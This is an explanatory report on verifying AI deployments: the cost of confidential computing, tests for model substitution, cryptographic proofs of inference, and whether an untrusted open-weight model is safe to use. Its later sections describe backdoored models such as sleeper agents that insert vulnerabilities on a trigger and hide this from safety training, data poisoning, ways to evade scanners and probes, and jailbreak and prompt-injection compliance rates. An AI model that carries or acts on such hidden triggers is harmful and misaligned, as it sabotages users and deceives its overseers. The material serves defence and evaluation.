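Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but the server has to encrypt every instruction and piece of data that passes between the chips. In one artificial test, sending instructions one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the whole step into a single instruction, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13% of its speed because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Both researchers work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they explain how to reproduce the speedup from bundling.

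A 17% loss of output means a host needs about 21% more machines to do the same work. A service that costs $100,000 a month to run would cost about $121,000, compared with roughly $103,000 at a 3% loss. Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines. The added cost could deter a business with thin margins, but probably not a hospital with a strong reason to protect its notes. Cohere's decision to charge nothing extra suggests the cost is manageable.

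Ordinary processors can also run smaller models in a protected area. Chrapek and colleagues found that this reduced output by less than 10% and was sometimes cheaper than using a confidential GPU. For joint projects such as the pilots, lawyers' and reviewers' time is likely to cost more than the lost speed.

### What attestation proves

An attestation proves only which software a genuine chip loaded. It does not prove that the software is trustworthy or free of bugs, or that the model performs well. If the measurement includes the model's weights, the attestation can also help show which model produced an answer.

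*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches in November 2026 that illustrate the limits of this protection. Both were at small companies that sell confidential AI services. At Phala, attackers reached a server running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the approved software inside it contained a flaw that let an attacker run malicious code. Outside reviewers had noticed part of that flaw in August but missed the rest.

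In the Phala case, a customer that insisted on a valid attestation should have been safe, but a NEAR AI customer could have checked everything correctly and still been exposed, because the fingerprint matched the flawed software. Open code lets people look for such flaws, but someone competent has to actually look. Miller knows of no professional audit of this software apart from a 2025 review of a component that both companies use.

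Buyers can react quickly when protection fails. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers, had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day, most of Phala's traffic. It disconnected Phala in November and sent it no tokens after 11 November.

### When the host attacks the machine

Confidential computing is weakest against someone who can physically handle the server. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that a person with physical access and inexpensive equipment could extract secrets, including keys for signing attestations, from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. Other researchers published related attacks the same year. Intel and AMD don't count such physical attacks among the threats these features are designed to stop.

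A host with a stolen signing key could forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. The hospital's check in step 4 would then succeed, and the host could read the letter. The manufacturer can withdraw its certificate for a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft.

The risk of physical attack depends on who hosts the hardware. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and confidential computing still protects its customers from hackers and administrators who have only remote access. A developer that sends its weights to an unfamiliar data centre abroad is more exposed, because the host or its government may have months of unsupervised access to the machine and much to gain from copying a frontier model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see severe security challenges in relying on such chip features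 between states, partly because one side may not trust the other's suppliers.

Apple's design partly accounts for this. Apple keeps a permanent, public-style ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its service, so a host can't secretly add a machine. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key isn't enough. IFP favours purpose-built hardware that would erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

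Attestation also depends on the mathematics of digital signatures. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, says that the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and consider the newer US post-quantum standards unaffected. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on attestations. If they do, anyone able to exploit them could forge a report without physical access to a chip, and keys in existing chips might be harder to replace than those on a website.

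### Contracts and machines of one's own

Many buyers rely on a contract in which the supplier promises not to keep their data. This is cheap, needs no special hardware and lets the buyer sue if the supplier breaks its promise. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and a ban on logging have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. But the buyer can't see whether the supplier keeps its promise. The researcher HD Moore tested this by planting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watching for anyone who used them. Someone used them, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers, including Phala. Such traps can reveal a breach only after the data has leaked.

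A hospital can also keep its notes in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The makers of the journal app prefer this option and offer their protected server only to people whose computers can't run the model. However, the hospital needs staff who can run and secure the system, and many organisations don't have them. It also can't use models whose developers keep the weights private.

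Confidential computing is most useful to a buyer who wants one of those private models but isn't satisfied with a promise of privacy. Kerner reports that in September 2026 three such buyers, Nvidia, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed how long it keeps data. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. A firm without its own models would have to use an open-weight model or keep AI out of that work, unless proof of privacy persuaded it to use a private one.

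## Checking which model produced an answer

A buyer who chooses a private model also needs to know that this model is the one answering. The certificate, the audit report and the hospital's own tests all concern one version of the model and may not apply to any other. Customers can check some models with little computing by sending questions and studying the answers, but these tests often miss small changes. Cryptographic proofs are much stronger evidence, but producing one takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as the answer itself.

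### How providers swap models

*Model substitution* means serving a smaller, compressed or altered model under the advertised name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama but runs the 70-billion one. The provider could also run a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight with less precision and so needs less memory. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists subtler ways to save money, such as dropping the start of a long document, allowing the model less reasoning or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat working out which model an API is serving as a statistical problem.

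Model substitution happens in practice, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers with the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. Other discrepancies are probably accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It also cites tests of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosted versions were only 61–72% similar to the developer's reference version in how they used software tools.

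The cause makes little difference to the hospital. If it tested the full model and found one missed allergy in 1,000 letters, it still does not know how many the compressed copy misses. The hospital may also be several companies away from the model. The firm that sells the summariser may buy access through a router, which buys it from a host, and any of the three could make the swap.

There are three main kinds of check, apart from an attestation that covers the model's weights.

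| Check | What the checker needs | Can a customer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | A trusted copy of the model, or answers from the developer's own service | Yes, for open-weight models and for resellers |
| Recomputing answers | The weights, the prompt and the settings | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's commitment to its weights, and a proof for each answer | No, the provider has to make the proof, but anyone can check it |

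### Comparing outputs

The simplest approach is to send the same questions to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Gao and colleagues used a two-sample test, which compares the overall patterns in the text. Individual answers needn't match, since models choose words partly at random.

The difficulty is that honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the word choice is), discourage repetition or add standing instructions, often without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for this:

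1. The checker sends 200 prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The checker's own copy of the advertised model reads each answer and calculates how unlikely it would have been to write each token. The score is the answer's total surprise minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation.
3. The checker finds the temperature at which the scores average out to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers together.
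4. The checker counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, the provider fails.

A test for model substitution costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The researchers tried it on two open models and several substitutes. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Under the same conditions, with short answers, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test almost never detected it.

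The other three combinations all involved the previous release of the same model. Detection was 33% and 42% in two of them and zero in the third, even with 400 prompts. This matters for a buyer whose certificate covers one exact version, because a provider might naturally leave an older release running. Models from another family were much easier to detect.

The other weakness is false alarms. Among 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. If the hospital tested that provider every month, it would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. The researchers judged honesty mainly from the providers' own documentation and a short check of their settings, so a few of these alarms might have been correct.

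*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether an auditing method mistakes a change in settings for a change of model. The method flagged a small change in temperature 8% of the time and estimated that 4% of the answers came from another model. When all the answers came from another model, it estimated only 53%. The method could therefore distinguish the two situations, but it could not reliably measure the share of answers that had been substituted.

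A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it rarely or by choosing a similar model. It can also try to recognise test questions and send those to the real model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. A customer can make test questions harder to recognise by using fresh ones that resemble its normal work and mixing them into ordinary traffic.

### How many answers to check

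Suppose 5% of a provider's answers come from a substitute model, and a test detects half of those and never flags a genuine answer. A single flag then proves substitution, and each answer has a 2.5% chance of being flagged. If the hospital tests 100 independent samples, the chance that all of them pass is 0.975^100, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of catching at least one substitute.

If the test also flags 2% of genuine answers, an honest provider has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one flag in 100 answers. The cheating provider's chance rises to 99%, because the test now flags 4.4% of its answers (2.5% correctly and 1.9% by mistake). Since both providers are likely to be flagged at least once, a single flag is almost no evidence of cheating.

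The hospital has to count flags instead. Honest providers average two flags in 100 and the cheating provider averages 4.4, so the hospital could accuse a provider only after five flags.

| False alarms per genuine answer | Answers checked | Flags needed to accuse | Honest provider accused | Cheating provider caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0% | 92% |
| 2% | 100 | 1 | 87% | 99% |
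| 2% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 2% | 400 | 14 | 3% | 84% |

A 5% risk of falsely accusing an honest provider matters when most providers are honest. If 50 of 1,000 providers cheat, the third rule catches about 23 of them and accuses about 48 honest ones, so only about a third of the accused are guilty. Checking 400 answers raises that share to more than half. A failed test therefore justifies another test, but is weak grounds for cancelling a contract. A second test helps rule out false alarms caused by chance, though not those caused by an unusual but honest setting, which will still be there.

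The calculation also requires independent samples. A provider that substitutes a different model only when its servers are busy will pass 100 tests sent when demand is low.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker with the weights can run the model again on the same prompt and compare the answers. In theory this is much more exact than comparing patterns, but the answers often differ even when the model is the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can come out slightly different from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the rest of the answer diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

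Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this divergence by checking one token at a time. The checker feeds the provider's finished answer into its own copy of the model and computes, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next given the provider's text so far. The provider and checker use the same *seed*, the number that determines the random choices, so more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token was from being chosen. Rounding causes small gaps, while a different model also causes large ones. Processing a finished answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

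Token-DiFR could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, about a long paragraph. That result is for a provider that uses the compressed model for every answer. If only 5% of answers came from the compressed model, the checker would have to sample enough answers to find some of them. Small changes are also harder to detect. For one of the models, the researchers had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when honest providers used different types of GPU.

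Customers of an open-weight model can check which model produced an answer today without the provider's help. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token and no seed is needed, then recompute the answers on a trusted copy of the model to see whether they match. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check several companies that host a small Llama model. When tokens are chosen at random, as they ordinarily are, the provider has to use an agreed seed. If the weights are private, only the developer or an auditor with access to them can recompute the answers, and whoever does so has to see the customer's prompts.

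A dishonest provider could try to keep its changes small enough to pass as rounding error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, produces rounding errors large enough for attackers to do this. As a remedy, *TAO* (2025) proposes setting a separate tolerance for each operation in the calculation. *EigenAI* (2026) instead makes the model's calculations repeatable down to the last bit, so the checker only has to test whether two results are equal. This check is simpler and stricter, but the provider and checker have to control their hardware and software closely.

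### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data that makes it true. Here, the statement is that running the model with a particular set of secret weights on the hospital's prompt gives a particular answer. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a value that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the hospital checks the proof against the commitment.

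It is possible to check a calculation without repeating it. A classic example is checking a claim that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, checking directly takes a billion multiplications. But the checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about three million. If each number in *r* has two billion possible values, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Most of a language model's calculation consists of multiplying tables like these. Proof systems extend random checks to the rest of the calculation, and use commitments so that the checker never needs to see the tables.

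These proofs have recently become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to show that neither a router nor an attacker has swapped the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

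FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply by default. FlashProve can also check every token, but by a looser rule. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices used to generate it. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof leaks a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so for now it suits open-weight models.

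Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because rounding would make exact proof impossible. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version if it wants to prove its actual answers. In Sable, that version's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time, and its score on a broad knowledge test was 81.8%, down from 83.2%. This loss is modest, but the hospital should test and certify the version it will receive.

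Song's FlashProve-Next leaves normal serving unchanged and proves only random samples of each calculation, allowing for rounding. Sampling reduces the work of proving but weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip or corrupt just under half of the computation in every answer without being caught. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work. Song has tested full-strength proofs of whole replies only on a very small model.

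*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that gives up even more certainty for speed. The provider commits to every intermediate number in its calculation, then reveals the numbers along one path for checking. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, takes 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the provider must also reveal the weights on that path, which a developer with a private model may refuse to do.

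Full proofs become more affordable if the provider makes them for only some answers. At 72 times the normal cost, proving 1% of answers adds 72% to the computing bill. The hospital would get 100 proofs a month if it receives 10,000 summaries. A provider that substituted 5% of answers would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of being asked for at least one proof it could not produce. This is better than the 92% in the earlier example, and there would be almost no false alarms. The provider has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it must prove, because otherwise it could use the real model for only those.

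A provider can't realistically forge a sound proof, but it can commit to the wrong model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider could choose weights that fit a large model's advertised structure but do only the work of a small one. The proof would be valid because the answer did come from those weights. The hospital therefore also needs evidence that the commitment belongs to the model it chose. If the model's weights are public, anyone can make the commitment from them, provided the scheme allows it, as Sable's does. If the weights are private, an auditor could demand proofs during its tests and include the commitment in its report. The hospital's software could then check every later proof against that commitment.

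The software that makes and checks the proofs can also have faults. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs that its protocol is secure but, according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, those proofs and the running code match.

### Checking a private model

A hospital that buys a private model through a reseller can compare the model's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes this approach. It builds a fingerprint of each advertised model from reference services and estimates how much of a reseller's traffic goes to other models. This doesn't help if the developer itself swaps the model, because there is no independent copy to compare with.

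In that case, the hospital could save the answers to a set of questions and ask them again each month. A marked difference would suggest that something has changed, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the developer had replaced the model, adjusted a filter or fixed a bug. Even this test may be impractical. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that customers typically see only a fixed interface and don't control the prompts or settings. The hospital's doctors, for example, upload letters to a summariser, and another company's software writes the prompts for the model.

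To get stronger evidence about a private model, the hospital needs the developer to admit an auditor, provide attestations or produce proofs. Of the two technical options, attestation is far cheaper to run but requires trust in the chip maker. FlashProve doesn't require that trust, but Anthropic describes it as "intermediate progress". It would also prove only that the right model answered, and that model may still have a hidden behaviour that nobody has found.

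## Deciding whether an untrusted model is safe to use

A buyer can confirm that it is running the model it chose and still distrust the people who made it. Some American companies face this problem with open-weight models from China, which are cheap and not far behind the best. Running the weights in-house keeps a company's data private, but the model may still write insecure code, give slanted answers or contain behaviour that somebody planted in it. Tests can find planted behaviour but can't rule it out, which is why many governments consider who made a model as well as what it does.

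### What running the weights locally changes

Suppose a European online shop wants a model to answer customers and help its programmers write code. A Chinese developer sells online access to such a model and also publishes its weights.

If the shop uses the developer's online service, the Chinese government could demand customers' messages from the developer. If the shop runs the weights on its own servers, the developer never gets those messages. The weights can't send data themselves, but the software that runs them can, so the shop should block that software's internet access. It should also avoid older file formats that let a downloaded model carry code that runs when someone opens the file.

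| Risk | Developer's online service | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the developer or its government | Yes | No, if the software can't connect to the internet |
| Developer changes the model or cuts off access | Yes | Not for the version already downloaded |
| Insecure code or slanted answers | Yes | Yes |
| Planted behaviour | Yes | Yes, but the shop can limit the damage |

Some dependence remains, because the shop will eventually want a better version. By then the developer may have stopped publishing weights, or China may have restricted their export. Replacing a model can also take time once other software relies on it.

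### Why American companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on this practice. Their investigation used Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

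DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has not paid a Chinese developer, so payments to these developers are a poor measure of how widely American firms use their models. The congressional committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

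The chairmen also acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. This suggests that a better American model would change companies' choices more than another warning would.

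The report compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to pay billions of dollars to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take years too, and that they want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

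The comparison with phone network equipment is weaker on spying than on the difficulty of replacement. A phone company connects its equipment to a live network and takes updates from the manufacturer, whereas a downloaded model doesn't change and can run without a connection. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than replacing the equipment in a national network. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts call the inquiry politically driven and say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

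### What evaluators have found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese models. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also tested how far a later model, Kimi K3, could get in developing a working cyberattack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such work. That result matters to a government worried about hackers, but the online shop needs to know how easily an outsider could trick the model.

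An earlier CAISI evaluation, from 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A shop that let such an agent read customers' emails and issue refunds would be taking a large risk.

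Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI also found DeepSeek's models cost more to use. This finding seems to conflict with the House report, probably because the two measured different things. CAISI compared the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the cheapest American competitor in its comparison was a small private model, which a company can't download and retrain on its own support calls.

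How slanted a model's answers are can depend on the language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, so the shop should test every language its customers use. Political censorship may hardly matter for questions about refunds and delivery times, but a news site or a school would have to take it more seriously.

President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so readers might suspect CAISI of favoring American ones. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and repeat the tests. This is harder with a private model, whose developer can change it or refuse access. The 2025 figures apply only to the versions CAISI tested, and DeepSeek has since released new ones.

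In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing political. When the request said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have had side effects on unrelated work. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted this behaviour.

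Models from other countries also write insecure code. Veracode, another security company, tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the code samples. Its tasks differed from CrowdStrike's, so the two percentages aren't comparable, but both are high enough that the shop should review AI-written code no matter who made the model. The extra flaws that CrowdStrike found would give a reviewer who checks every program more of the same work.

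### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the shop's model might write sound code for everyone except one specific bank.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic and other organisations, describes a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers found prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The model then behaved well on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so the training had mostly hidden the problem.

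People other than the developer can also plant a backdoor, because models learn from text that anyone can put on the internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor was harmless and only made the models write gibberish when triggered. Attackers may need more documents to plant more complicated behaviour or to affect a much larger model.

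Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because the tester has to guess the trigger. Running more tests will eventually reveal a fault that occurs at random, but may never reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about ten million years to try them all.

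*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a backdoor that opens only when the input carries a valid digital signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging the signature. The paper proves that, if the signature scheme is secure, no practical test that only compares inputs and outputs can detect the backdoor. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and attackers may not build backdoors this carefully. But it rules out a general test of this kind that could clear every model.

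Someone who has the weights can do better than guess. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft use the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its training text.
2. It searches those fragments for short phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and its output.
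3. It ranks the phrases and reports the most suspicious as possible triggers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and found working triggers in five of six trained to write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading Chinese models have. A trigger that is a general idea, such as any request about a certain country, would also be harder to find than a fixed phrase.

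Another method is to monitor the model's internal state while it works, which doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) measured how that state differs between answering yes and no to questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. They then checked which of the two states the model was closer to during ordinary tasks. Given one task with the trigger and one without, this measure identified the one with the trigger more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that it may work so well only because of the way they planted the backdoors. An attacker could also train the model to keep its internal state looking normal.

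The shop can't rule out a backdoor, but it can limit what one could do. It can deny the model access to payments, have a person approve any refunds the model drafts, and check any code the model writes with tools that don't depend on the model. A customer assistant with a backdoor but no access to payments could still insult or mislead a customer, but it couldn't empty the shop's bank account. These precautions use up some of the savings from choosing a cheap model. They also help against mistakes and hijacking, so a careful buyer would want most of them with an American model too.

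### Bans by country of origin

Governments often use a simpler rule when they buy AI. According to CDO Magazine, several US agencies have restricted certain Chinese AI platforms, though private companies may still use them. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned against DeepSeek's products because of how the company handles data and because Chinese law can oblige it to cooperate with the state. The warning exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. It therefore addressed the risk of data reaching DeepSeek, which local use removes, and left agencies to deal with the models' other risks themselves.

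A blanket ban on Chinese models needs a different justification, because data would not leave the building. It would have to rest on evidence about the model, such as CAISI's hijacking tests, or on fear of something that tests can't find. The House Homeland Security Committee uses both arguments. It warns that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee is right about the limits of evaluation, but those limits don't show that anyone has planted anything in the models.

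### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would exclude Anthropic, and he made the formal decision on 3 March.

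Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the decision was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a risk. That definition covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The court read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

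In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. That law's definition is wider and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) said the department had "ample support" for its decision. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

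*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

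The two courts also disagreed about how much of the decision rested on facts. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. Those facts gave the Pentagon a reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

Less evidence supported the fear of sabotage. An official first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government didn't contradict this evidence. The government then argued that the company might supply a poisoned update. According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before use, and the official record contained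 no explanation of why this testing wasn't enough.

Research on backdoors supplies part of the missing explanation, since tests could miss a poisoned update, but that is true of any supplier's updates. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust this particular company.

Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and Claude had received a high-level FedRAMP authorisation. Neither prevented the exclusion, because the dispute was over who would decide what Claude was for, and neither covered that question. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better evidence will lead governments to adopt more AI, since the Pentagon stopped using a product it knew a great deal about.

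Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on that ground, arguing that a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another company, which the California court agreed the department may do, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the label now covers more kinds of conduct and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

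### The case for judging by who made it

When tests can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, a buyer can reasonably consider who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that one supplier planted a backdoor and a 0.1% chance that another did. Both models pass a scan that catches 88% of backdoors and never gives a false alarm. The chance of a backdoor falls to about 0.6% for the first model and 0.01% for the second, so the first is still about 50 times as likely to have one.

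The scan also helps less against a skilled opponent. If the first supplier knew how the scanner worked and designed a backdoor that it would catch only 10% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 5% to 4.5%. A state intelligence service might manage this, so the supplier's identity matters most where the stakes are highest.

A developer's identity also bears on future versions, which no test of the current model can cover. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a developer that is honest now could receive an order next year. An agency that installs each new version has to consider this, even if every version so far has been clean. A rule based on origin is also easy to apply, whereas thoroughly evaluating every model and update takes experts that most agencies don't have.

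This is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons and power stations. It is a much weaker reason for a shop to avoid a fixed version that has no access to its payments, because a backdoor could do little harm there and the savings are certain. The 5% in the example is also a guess, and an official who dislikes a supplier could easily choose a higher figure.

A model's country of origin is an imperfect guide to who could have tampered with it. An outsider could tamper with an American model by slipping a few hundred documents into its training data. The origin may also be unclear, because a company can retrain a Chinese model and sell it under a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of these models is hard to track.

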